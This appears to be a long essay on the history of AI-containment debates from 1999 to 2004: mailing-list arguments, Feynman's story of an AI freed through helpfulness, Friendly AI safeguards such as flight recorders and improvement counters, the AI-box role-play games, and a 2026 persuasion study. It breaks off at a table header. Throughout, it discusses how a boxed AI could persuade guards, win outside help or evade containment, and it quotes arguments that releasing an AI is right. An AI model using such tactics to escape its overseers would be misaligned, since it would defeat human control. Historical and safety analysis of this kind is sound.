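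Yudkowsky replied on 13 December that the problem looks worse the smarter one is. He imagined guarding an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power, four times as smart as himself. The AI would run on an isolated computer and could only put text on a screen, and he would begin absolutely determined not to release it. He thought he knew enough about the mind to notice anything peculiar happening to his own and take a sledgehammer to the machine. The AI would therefore have to change his mind in steps too small to notice, so that he lost the will to destroy it before he realised what was happening. He thought this might be "a fair fight", but that he would eventually lose if he kept talking. The AI could "simply waltz out" if its guard was willing to discuss philosophy.

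The guard can win this contest only by destroying the machine, because every further conversation gives the AI another chance. Yet a guard who never talks to the AI gets nothing from it. Yudkowsky did not consider guards who take turns, or who ask narrow questions and send the answers to someone else to check. Any of these measures would make it harder for the AI to win a guard over in small steps, since it would have to start again with each new reader.

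Yudkowsky then undercut the scenario by saying that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend. Releasing it was "the correct thing to do", and he expected anyone with enough self-awareness to put up a fight to reach the same conclusion. This fits his view a year earlier that if something really is the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky 1998). Bostrom was not at all certain of this, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. So in 1999 Yudkowsky, the list's most forceful critic of boxes, thought them wrong as well as useless, and he predicted that guards would give in partly because he believed they should. He tested the power of persuasion in the AI-box games of 2002.

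About an hour later Ross Finlayson sent a calmer answer. He asked whether "ten or twenty times smarter than a human" meant an IQ of 1,000 or 2,000, or the thinking speed of ten or twenty average people. He wanted people to monitor an AI more closely as it grew more powerful, and to check whether anything it could send to a terminal or a network could do harm. He thought it should face the same access controls as any human. The AI might win the argument about leaving its box, perhaps rightly, but people could still keep it out of sensitive areas. He also thought they should be able to stop its program, which would be harder if it ran on many machines at once.

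Finlayson proposed restricting access to the things worth protecting instead of confining the AI, so persuading a single guard would no longer be enough to defeat the safeguards. He gave no details, and a superintelligence might defeat his access controls as easily as any box. For a system of roughly human ability, though, his suggestion is one of the more practical ones in these threads, but nobody seems to have developed it further.

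### Resource limits and space heaters

The October 2000 discussion began with a dispute about whether AI, nanotechnology and the copying of human minds into computers would all end in disaster. On 2 October James Rogers complained that most plans for AI were "grossly negligent" about deployment. He wanted developers to run deployment like a military operation, with a vast number of contingency plans, and to put hard limits on the AI's computing resources until those plans were ready. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful and would earn enough money to start moving people off the planet. He could then watch the release of an unconstrained AI from a very safe distance.

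Rogers had seen no convincing argument that controlled growth was impossible, since an AI has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. That rules out magical escapes, but an AI could still persuade someone to release it without breaking any law of physics. His resource limits are a better idea. Most earlier proposals tried to contain a mind however capable it became, whereas a cap on computing power is meant to stop it from becoming too capable to contain. The cap's value depends on how much ability a clever AI can gain on fixed hardware by improving its own software, which nobody on the list could estimate.

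Dan Fabulich answered that an AI much smarter than people could convince them to let it out, especially if its arguments reached a wider public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping such an AI locked up while it begged for a little access, even monitored access ("Just a web browser!"). People could deny it all communication, but then they would have "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off.

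Fabulich foresaw requests to give AI outside access, but he expected the AI to make them. When companies gave language models web browsers two decades later, it was customers who wanted the feature. He also considered only two options, an AI that can persuade people and one that is no more useful than a space heater, and overlooked everything in between. For example, an AI that may only return a proof for a computer to check can do valuable work with very little opportunity to plead.

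Brian Atkins had changed his emphasis since 1998, when he asked whether a single building could contain an AI. He was now director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky also represented on the list. He told Rogers that within twenty years at most, hackers and scientists would be creating AIs everywhere, and that there would probably be no "Turing Police" (a name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*) to track them down and contain them. Rogers disliked the idea of such a police force on principle.

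Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. Rogers expected the intelligence of AI systems to rise fairly slowly and saw no reason for a superintelligence to appear overnight. He thought an arms race was plausible, with each government expanding its AI as fast as it could while still, in theory, controlling it. J. R. Molloy replied the next day that an arms race would provide just the motive for an overnight leap. Hal Finney doubted the twenty-year limit because the growth in computer speed might level off and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. A slower rise would give developers more time to test precautions on systems they could still understand, so people who expected one had more reason to work on containment.

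Whenever Drexler or the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle spoke in public, they described safeguards, such as Merkle's design for replicators that depend on instructions broadcast from outside. In November, after Atkins had joked about the institute's bunker and "small arsenal of weapons", Spike Jones asked him seriously what the institute's equivalent was and whether there would be an off switch. The organiser of an Extropy Institute retreat planned for early 2001 wrote in *AI safeguards* that the retreat's topics already included the feasibility of safeguards, under the title "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?"

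### Whether a box enslaves its occupant

Brown had made a moral objection before he listed his five practical ones in October 1999. He wrote that anybody who proposes to keep a sentient AI in a simulated world and make it work is by definition discussing how to enslave a sentient being. If the AI ever found out, he argued, it would have "a perfectly legitimate grievance", and its keepers would have turned the story of AIs that hate and exterminate humanity into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

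That combines a moral claim with a prediction, and each needs different support. The claim about slavery holds only if the AI is sentient, in the sense that things can go well or badly for it. The prediction holds only if the AI has a reason to resist captivity, such as resentment. Clemmensen's 1998 argument gives a reason that doesn't depend on feelings, which is that an AI that wants to paint things red can paint more of them outside the box. But that AI would resist even the kindest keepers, so treating it well would not make anyone safer. Brown's warning about self-inflicted hatred applies only to minds that respond to injustice somewhat as people do.

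The alternative to confining an AI was to give it values that made confinement unnecessary, but Brown also doubted that approach. In February 1999 Bostrom wanted AIs to have respect for human rights as a fundamental value, with cruder safeguards for machines, such as household robots, that could not yet fully understand it. Brown accepted safeguards for simple machines but did not trust built-in values to remain unchanged in a mind with free will. He thought a rule against harming humans could grow into a rule against harming any living thing, and a machine that also believed in using force to prevent murder might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. He preferred to explain human morality to the new minds and let them decide for themselves. If they adopted a morality that people disliked, he wrote the next day, it would be because "our own values naturally lead to that position".

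Michael Lorrey defended built-in values on moral grounds. He argued that it is wrong to change an existing being against its will, but that choosing the design of one that does not yet exist is like choosing a future child's genes. The AI would regard its values as its own and would resist anyone who tried to remove them. Brown found this "interesting, and rather disturbing", and reserved judgement. If Lorrey was right, his distinction counts against boxes, because they restrain a mind that already exists. It also permits designing a mind to be content in a box, which many people would find worse than confining it.

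The moral objection applies more strongly to Bradbury's plan than to Atkins's building. A prisoner in a cell at least knows he is confined, whereas the simulated AI would live under constant surveillance in a world its keepers had invented to deceive it. They could also delete it on suspicion, which would be execution without trial if it were sentient.

About a decade later, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covered, in consecutive sections, how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and how to judge whether an AI has moral status. An essay in the magazine Mindplex separates a moral objection to confining AI from a practical one. It presents a blunt reply to the moral objection, which is that nobody winces when someone switches off a calculator and that a system could write sonnets as good as Shakespeare's without having feelings. The essayist calls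 this "a feisty answer" and bases the case against confinement on the practical objection.

Nobody disputes that some machines, such as the calculator, have no interests. Whether a particular AI has them is a separate question, and its ability to write good sonnets doesn't settle it. People who are unsure have to weigh a possible wrong to the machine against a possible disaster for everyone else, and quarantine may be a better comparison for that than slavery. Governments sometimes quarantine travellers who have done nothing wrong, because they may carry a dangerous disease. Most people accept this if the confinement is no longer or harsher than the danger requires. A developer could defend boxing a new AI for some weeks of tests in the same way, but not keeping it boxed for years because its work is profitable. Brown objected to a plan for getting "useful work" out of a captive.

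## The "AI jail" debate and the turn to Friendly AI, 2001 to 2004

In June 2001, subscribers to SL4 argued, under the subject line "Effective(?) AI Jail", about whether anyone could confine a superintelligence until they knew its goals. Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia five months earlier, described a hypothetical visit to a confined AI. In his scenario, Yudkowsky has done his best to make the AI Friendly, but nobody can be sure that he made no mistake. Wales goes into the box for 30 minutes, without a key, and types messages to the AI, including a threat to put "all 11 rounds" through its processor.

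In 1999 Yudkowsky had imagined a single guard who talked to the AI and could also release it. Wales separated the two jobs, so an AI that persuaded its visitor would still be behind a locked door. At Vinge's speedup of a million, a half-hour visit would give the AI 57 years to persuade the visitor. He could do nothing for it during the visit, but he would leave with whatever it had told him.

### Feynman's model prisoner

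Carl Feynman, another subscriber, replied on 15 June. He agreed that a superintelligence is easy to keep in a box if the aim is never to let it out. But he said a jail also needs a rule for release, and he asked Wales when the machine would get out. He then told a story in which the machine gets out even though everyone is very suspicious of it.

The first visitor comes back with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets advice that reconciles her with her husband. The third gets a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the fourth gets spiritual insights that start a mass movement and bring thousands of people peace of mind. The fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The machine is always very nice and never asks for its freedom.

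Then the visitors return with requests. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to let the machine run a mutual fund, and the happy wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The mathematician wants to correspond with it. The guru's followers plan a peaceful vigil on the jailers' lawn until they can have personal counselling. The pharmacologist wants to give it a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and a supply of mentally ill patients. Feynman asked whether, even if the jailers refuse them all, their board of directors will refuse, or the government, or the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape.

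In Feynman's scenario, the jailers give in, and the machine soon controls billions of dollars and has an organised following, the trust of thousands of people and a squad of people with heavily rebuilt brains. All is well if it stays nice, but if it doesn't, Feynman wrote, "we go straight to hell", and nobody can do anything about it. He concluded that people should build the machine Friendly from the start, because no jail can hold a superintelligence for long if people outside really want to talk to it.

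The AI in Feynman's story does not need to manipulate anyone. Its stock tips make money, its pill works, and its visitors are right to be grateful. Feynman believed that a superintelligence could control people's minds, but he knew that some subscribers disagreed, and he thought his example was stronger without that assumption. Eight months earlier, Dan Fabulich had imagined the public giving in to an AI that begged for a web browser. In Feynman's story, the AI's admirers beg on its behalf. Yudkowsky still thought the question to settle was whether an AI could persuade people to let it out. In July 2002, while he was testing this by wager, he wrote that proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, were moot if people could not keep the AI in.

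Feynman's question about release is hard to answer because a Friendly machine and an unFriendly one would behave the same way in jail. Both would give away proofs and cures, the first to help people and the second to get out. If the jailers start out thinking it as likely as not that the machine is Friendly, they should still think so after any number of visits, because this help shows how able the machine is but not what its goals are. A parole board has the same problem with a prisoner who knows that it is watching, but the board can at least look up how earlier prisoners behaved after release.

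The story moves too quickly from the five requests to the AI's release. The mathematician only wants letters, and a computer can check a proof, so the jailers could grant that request and still refuse the pharmacologist. Governments also withhold things that people badly want. After AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration in 1988 to demand experimental drugs, the agency soon sped up its procedures but did not give up testing. Such pressure usually loosens a rule before it ends it. If a jail had no legal backing and the company running it could earn billions from its prisoner, the company would probably loosen the rules a great deal.

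### What happened when AI became popular

More than a billion people now use AI. Companies released language models to the public because people found them useful, and no AI had to hypnotise a gatekeeper first. Users ask the models for help with their investments, marriages, faith and health, much as Feynman's visitors did. Even the mathematician's gift, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was produced with AI in November 2026.

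Some of the smaller details also have recent counterparts. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from its chatbot again in February 2026 despite more protests, so the users had only delayed its removal. The backup tape has a counterpart in Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody posted a copy on a public forum about a week later.

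The parallel fails at the start, because Feynman's machine begins in jail and its admirers have to overcome reluctant jailers, whereas nobody jailed the language models first. Companies built them to sell and released them by choice, with rivals close behind, which fits Vinge's argument from competition at least as well as Feynman's argument from popularity. These events support Feynman's claim that people will hand a helpful AI their money and their confidence without proof of its goals. They are much weaker evidence about whether a determined jailer would give in, because there was hardly a jailer to pressure.

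### Goals before walls

On the day of Feynman's message, the Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length case for the same conclusion. It set out how to build an AI that would benefit people and keep doing so after improving itself far beyond them. Yudkowsky rejected any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. He wrote that such solutions might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". That ruled out relying on Rogers's limits on computing power or Bradbury's simulated world.

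Yudkowsky also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He called this assumption "conservative" in the engineering sense, as when a bridge designer plans for ten times the expected traffic, even though someone forecasting toll revenue would be conservative to assume half. He wanted designers to plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within hours or weeks, can hide its thoughts, and leaves no chance to shut down a faulty first version. An AI that stayed Friendly under those conditions should also stay Friendly under easier ones.

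A designer can adopt such an assumption without believing it, but Yudkowsky believed much of it. He wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff both because it was the safest course to plan for and because he thought it the most likely.

Yudkowsky's main reason for starting with goals was that an AI becomes harder to contain as it grows more intelligent, but if it wants to be Friendly, it also gets better at working out what that requires and at finding its makers' mistakes. He thought that programmers were nearly certain to make some. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as uncertain and to take what the programmers told it as evidence about the right ones. Their corrections would then give it information it wanted, so it would have no reason to resist them.

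Yudkowsky thought everything depended on the AI wanting to be Friendly: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He gave the example of Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but didn't, because he cared about people and would have hurt them if he had turned evil. A Friendly AI would be able to rewrite its own goals but would decline for the same reason.

Yudkowsky blamed most of the interest in restraints on what he called the "adversarial attitude". He thought people imagine an AI as a resentful slave because humans evolved among tribal rivals and learned to watch for betrayal. They then add safeguard after safeguard against a rebellion that the AI has no motive to attempt. Once programmers force even one feature on an AI against its own reasoning, he argued, they need an inhibition to protect that feature and more inhibitions to protect the first. Every gain in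 the AI's understanding then becomes a threat. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp" and joked that anyone who began to think in terms of "controlling" the AI would lose their licence as a Friendship programmer.

Yudkowsky's argument answers Billy Brown's 1999 warning that a captive AI would hate its keepers. He held that resentment is a complicated product of evolution and would no more appear in source code by accident than pizza would grow on palm trees. This is a good argument about a mind that programmers write line by line. But language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up human habits in a way he did not consider.

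### Safeguards the AI would agree to

Yudkowsky wanted any AI he built to have safeguards. He expected a Friendly AI to want them too, because a programming error or stray radiation could turn it into something it would itself consider dangerous. Programmers could explain this to a young AI and ask it to help protect everyone from what it might become.

For example, he wanted the AI to adopt a rule against hiding its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He admitted that concealment could be right in rare cases, such as when the programmers were about to damage the AI's goals by mistake. But a future AI that believed it had a good reason to hide something would more likely be malfunctioning than correct, and its reasoning might look the same to it either way. The present AI should therefore support a safeguard that its later self couldn't defeat. He suggested a "poor man's flight recorder",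 which writes a readable version of the AI's stream of thought to storage that the AI cannot alter. If the AI began to plan a deception, the recorder would save the plan before the AI could carry it out.

Yudkowsky's most concrete precaution was a counter for self-improvements. For example, a system that normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day should stop improving and call in the programmers once it has made 50,000 without their approval. At 51,000 it should save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 a separate emergency routine should shut it down if it is still running. The system should check the counter after each improvement rather than once an hour, because a fast machine could go "a very, very long way in an hour". Yudkowsky acknowledged that a few very large improvements would not trigger the counter, and that a mature AI would notice the mechanism and have to agree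 with it. He still recommended the counter for every self-improving program, including primitive ones.

He recognised a gap in these safeguards. An AI that is still Friendly enough to obey the rule against concealment probably doesn't need it, and one that has stopped being Friendly will probably ignore it. He answered that the two can be the same AI at different times, so today's version can help to restrain tomorrow's. That works if the AI goes wrong later, but if it was never Friendly, the programmers are asking an adversary to help design its own restraints, which was the flaw in Good's proviso.

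An ordinary box might help in that case, but Yudkowsky gave it little credit. He wrote that an unFriendly superintelligence on the internet is "definitely a total loss for humanity", and that one locked in a basement with only a text terminal is "probably" a total loss, which leaves some chance that the basement would help. Elsewhere in the document he argued that stakes this high make even small probabilities matter, and he recommended overdesign wherever it takes very little effort. He had a strong case against relying on a box, but by his own reasoning a locked basement is a sensible addition to good goals, and a Friendly AI should agree to it as readily as to the flight recorder.

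### Hard and soft takeoff

The argument for giving AI the right goals also gained support on the Extropians list. In June 2002 Eugen Leitl wanted to hold back AI research until people could copy human minds into computers, so that those minds could protect everyone else. Rafal Smigrodzki liked this better than Yudkowsky's plan, but he doubted that anyone could slow the research for long enough. He settled on "an escape forward", which meant building a Friendly AI on purpose before somebody built an unFriendly one by accident. Leitl replied that he estimated the risk differently.

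An argument on SL4 about regulation showed how much depended on speed. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin thought the government would have to regulate AI to make it safe, and his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the political process. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

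Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, thought the two sides were describing different futures. A hard takeoff involves a radical insight and a single AI that improves itself very fast. In a soft takeoff, true AI arrives gradually, which leaves room for government regulation, careful peer review and many other safeguards. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring those safeguards, while much of what the institute said applied to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

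Hibbard replied on 26 May that real machine intelligence was decades away, and that it would take years or even decades more to far exceed people. One reason he gave was the "grounding problem": a machine can't reason intelligently about horses until it connects the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He argued that no current research was making real progress on this. Another reason was that good judgement comes from experience, which people need decades to acquire. He thought a superintelligence might learn faster but also have more to learn.

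That would give the public time to be frightened and politicians time to act. Hibbard thought unsafe AI was almost certain without regulation. He thought outlaw projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their large computers and clever staff, while the government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also expected whistle-blowers to expose secret work, and found it hard to imagine a safe outcome created in secret. Yudkowsky's document had given nearly the opposite advice. It said that unless society had changed a great deal, a project in a hard takeoff should call an adviser at the institute, who should tell nobody else.

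Yudkowsky answered by asking Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if the government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had defeated every supporter of regulation so far. Hibbard replied that his argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, which gave a reason to look for a rule but didn't supply one. Yudkowsky had already written a plausible one himself. A law requiring an improvements counter in every self-improving program would be specific and easy to obey, and an inspector could check the code for the counter.

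Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard believed that safety depended mainly on the machine's values, and he did not use his extra decades to defend boxes. He proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. He also proposed, much as Drexler had, that independently designed safe AIs check one another's designs. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the danger of rewarding happiness this way with an AI that is trained to make people smile and might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

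The speed of takeoff matters even more for boxes than for regulation. Suppose developers need a month to design and test each improvement to a box. If AI takes ten years to go from human ability to far above it, they have time for about 120 attempts, many of them on systems too weak to exploit the mistakes. If it takes a week, they have time for none, and a box built for something like a clever human has to hold a superintelligence. The period in which a boxed AI is both useful and containable then shrinks from years to hours.

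An AI's goals also have to survive a hard takeoff, and wrong goals would be just as impossible to correct afterwards as a failed box. A fast takeoff is therefore an argument against boxes only if good goals are easier than a secure box to get right the first time. Yudkowsky thought they were, because a Friendly AI would help repair its own flaws, while a boxed AI would exploit the flaws in its box. Someone who doubted that programmers could get an AI to want even roughly the right things would have no reason to prefer his plan.

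A soft takeoff creates a different problem for people trying to confine an AI. Feynman's story takes place in one, since a pill needs time to cure people and a guru needs time to gather a movement. James Rogers, who in 2000 had called for hard limits on an AI's computing power, described a commercial version of the problem in April 2004, when another subscriber asked whether anyone could control a successful AI project. Rogers compared AI to money, which has no value unless its owner uses it. A stronger AI is worth more, but using it invites competition, and AI would be cheap to copy and relatively easy to steal. An owner who keeps the AI secret and restrained will fall behind more aggressive rivals, who stay ahead by strengthening their AIs as fast as possible until the AIs are too strong to control.

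Rogers expected both owners to lose control "sooner than later", though he thought AI was in theory somewhat more controllable than others on the list believed. His scenario requires that owners can't agree on limits and that nobody imposes any, which was Hibbard's case for regulation. A slow takeoff therefore gives engineers time to build a good box, but also gives the public and the market time to demand its removal.

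Goertzel later turned against the institute's position, partly because he disagreed about takeoff. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the position and had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff and probably become a superhuman mind whose values leave no room for human beings. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. Language models have since improved over years, which is closer to the soft takeoff that Hibbard expected than to Yudkowsky's hours or weeks. Progress could still speed up once AI does most AI research.

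## The AI-box games of 2002 and the evidence on persuasion

Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a boxed superintelligence would eventually persuade its guard to let it out. People who favoured boxes kept replying that a guard can always say no, but both sides were guessing. In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing the part of the AI himself, and on 6 July he told the Extropians list about the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

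His message opens with a conversation he expected readers to recognise. One person wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but a "transhuman" one, far cleverer than any person, would make them want to let it out. The first person cannot imagine anything such an AI could say to change their mind if they had firmly decided to refuse, so the second offers a bet.

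### The rules

Two people meet in a private text chat, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can resolve beforehand to believe whatever he likes, however strongly. He has to talk to the AI for at least two hours, and if he hasn't released it by the end, the person playing the AI pays him an agreed sum. Both players may announce the result, but they keep the conversation secret unless both agree to publish it.

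Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol only after the second game. For the first two, the players had agreed on little beyond the stake, the secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Under the protocol, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out, so tricking him into typing the words does not count. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper's player real money or favours, but the AI can promise the gatekeeper anything within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can declare that the AI has supplied one.

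The gatekeeper has more freedom and can refuse without giving a reason, argue illogically or step out of character, as long as he keeps paying attention. One member of the Something Awful web forums thought he could win by typing "No" every few minutes while he read other pages, but the protocol forbids that.

These rules suit the claim that Yudkowsky wanted to test. His opponents said that nothing anyone said could persuade them to let the AI out if they didn't want to. A single release by somebody who had said this refutes the claim, at least for that person. Even a long run of refusals would not have proved it, because a superintelligence might succeed where Yudkowsky failed.

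### The results

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and released the AI. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew about Russell's game and told Yudkowsky beforehand that it wasn't a proof. He too released the AI, but it took longer. Yudkowsky told the list that the game had lasted about four hours and explained that the gatekeeper only has to listen for two, so McFadzean could have stopped then and collected his $20.

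Three more games followed, for much more money. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled that people had started to offer him thousands of dollars, for example $5,000, if he could convince them to let him out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped, because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

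Yudkowsky's three later games cannot show whether gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose, because the players changed along with the stakes. A gatekeeper who gave in stood to miss out on $10 or $20 in the early games and to pay thousands in the later ones. Yudkowsky thought the later gatekeepers were merely curious and did not sincerely believe they could resist a superintelligence. The one who released him said afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and he continued to favour boxes as a precaution.

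Other people have played since, also with mixed results. A LessWrong member called Tuxedage reported a loss in January 2013, two wins early that September and two more losses by the end of the month. He chose the highest bidders as his last two opponents. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, and the price was $300 to play and $750 if the AI got out. He had also picked earlier opponents by their bids, so his record is no better a test of how money affects the outcome.

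Justin Corwin, who took up the game in 2002, played the largest series. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. His gatekeepers let him out on "many - but not all" occasions. This shows that Yudkowsky was not the only person who could persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI, but Corwin's success rate can't be calculated without the number of wins.

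Yudkowsky's own games also don't provide a reliable estimate of how often real guards would release an AI. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample of guards, three releases in five games would fit a true release rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community, whereas most real guards would have had training.

### One guard with a key

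The gatekeeper in these games has no colleagues or supervisor, and he alone can release the AI. Yudkowsky's protocol leaves out committees of gatekeepers and Jimmy Wales's arrangement, in which the person who talks to the AI cannot release it.

Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment* introduced players of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase to Yudkowsky's page, and they noticed this gap. A poster called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because a jail is a system that can check its jailers' decisions and punish the disloyal ones. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the computers, and especially of any link to the outside, to people who had little or no contact with the AI. Another poster pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but never get the keys to the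 cells.

Requiring several guards to agree might make release less likely. Yudkowsky's opponents released the AI three times in five. If three guards were each that likely to release it, decided independently, and all had to agree, they would release it about one time in five. But guards who hear the same arguments from the same AI are not independent, and one who has changed his mind can start persuading the others. Arenamontanus himself warned that a badly organised group can be very stupid, and another poster said much the same of parole boards. The benefit of a committee therefore depends on how its members work together, which the games did not test.

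Under the protocol, the AI also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint of a machine from it or lets it look things up on the internet, even though a real AI might by then be free. The game therefore leaves out escape through helpfulness, which is how Vinge's prisoners and Feynman's superintelligence both got free.

The games left out committees, which makes boxes look weaker than they need to be, and gifts, which makes them look stronger. They therefore provide little evidence about how long a well-run box would hold. They apply to a narrower case, in which one person who can open the box spends an evening talking to something that is trying to get out.

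The gatekeeper in these games lacks the time and advice a real one would have. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a later game, said he would answer many of a real AI's arguments by thinking about them overnight and asking other smart people. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper ask for a week to think, but the AI's player can reply that the week has passed, so the gatekeeper gets no actual chance to sleep on the question or ask anyone. The AI lost the later game, and the gatekeeper found it uninteresting.

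### Objections from the list

The Extropians began to criticise the games within a day of the announcement. Michael Wiik called the idea "ridiculous" because the AI's player could lie, and his first lie could be his agreement to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper had the final word on what broke the rules. The AI's player could not win until the gatekeeper sent an e-mail saying he had let the AI out, so the player could cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky thought getting that consent "shows something in itself".

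In the same message he explained why he played. People had told him they would build an AI and keep it in a box until it convinced them it was Friendly. He believed it could take control of the people around it without breaching any digital or physical precaution. They replied that they couldn't imagine being convinced against their will, and he wanted to show they were wrong.

Colin Hales objected to the premise because he could not see how an AI that had spent its whole life in a box could understand its jailer well enough to argue with him. He compared this to learning the piano by correspondence without a keyboard, ears or fingers. He argued that an AI that understood people must have learned about them by living in the world, so it was already free and letting it out meant nothing. In a second message, he added that an upbringing in isolation was "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing",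 and that he preferred an AI that learned to be nice through contact with people from its first day.

Yudkowsky mostly agreed that such an AI would never have been in the box. Both underestimated how much an AI could learn about people from text. A language model isolated as soon as its training ended would still know a great deal about guards from the text it was trained on.

Hal Finney was more impressed. He would never have believed that people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. But he wondered how firm it had been, since he did not know what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they let the AI out, or why they wanted to keep it in. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, suggest reasons for holding out, and publish the conversation, so that readers could judge how determined the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky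 found this "very interesting" and promised to suggest it next time.

Interviewing gatekeepers beforehand was the best suggestion in the thread, because it would have supplied some of the missing evidence without disclosing what the AI later said, and so would not have broken the secrecy rule. However, an interview cannot create a real danger, because even a gatekeeper who has just described the end of the world in vivid detail knows that there is no AI in the box.

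Anders Sandberg wanted to motivate the gatekeepers more by giving them a scenario to act out, with an audience, a committee of gatekeepers or both. He thought it might work best if the committee sat in one room and the AI spoke to them over a computer link. He wrote that he might try it with his gaming group, but that this could be too easy because they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation at their last session.

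Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to label any such result as role-play. He explained that players of a role-playing game want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas his experiment could have shown that the AI had none, and that would have been "a fair answer". He also suspected that a role-playing game would have to let the AI escape through a Trojan horse, such as the device Sandberg's group had accepted.

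The distinction is less sharp than he made it, because his gatekeepers were also pretending to guard an AI. They could drop the pretence at any time, which makes it harder to dismiss a release as politeness to the other player. But a gatekeeper who plays sincerely has to weigh the AI's imaginary promises and threats as if they were real, while standing to lose only $20 by being wrong. A real guard would have far more to fear, and also more to hope for, because the cures the AI offered might be real.

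### The secret transcripts

A subscriber called Zero Powers asked whether anyone could see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused, saying that secrecy was part of the point. He argued that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, whereas people who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to persuade themselves that it could never happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives a user complete control of a computer.

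The secrecy rule is reasonable because people are poor judges of what would have persuaded them, and publishing one conversation would have started an argument about whether that particular gatekeeper was weak. But the rule prevents anyone from finding out whether the AI won with a method that would work on a trained guard or one that depended on the exchange being a game. It also keeps useful information from defenders. A self-described scientist in the Eclipse Phase discussion said that if he had found out how easily an AI could talk its way out, he would want everybody to know how.

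There is good reason to believe the games took place, though the same poster doubted it. Russell and McFadzean were real participants in the debate, and the protocol required the gatekeeper to announce his defeat, so faking a win would have needed his help. Yudkowsky also volunteered that he had lost two games, which somebody inventing results would have had little reason to do. In the 2008 essay he denied having bribed the other player or violated the spirit of the experiment. Arenamontanus, who knew some of the people involved, thought them sincere, though possibly wrong or biased. He wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

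Yudkowsky had never claimed more than that, and described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". But they do show that some people who were sure they could not be talked into opening a box were wrong. A plan that relies on a guard's determination therefore needs more evidence of it than the guard's own assurance.

### Controlled experiments with real AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested language models against people who persuade competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data so that they could not change the tests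 unnoticed to fit the results.

The first three experiments tested opinions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards participants rated the same position again, and the researchers measured how much more the persuasive conversations had shifted ratings than the unrelated chats had.

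| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
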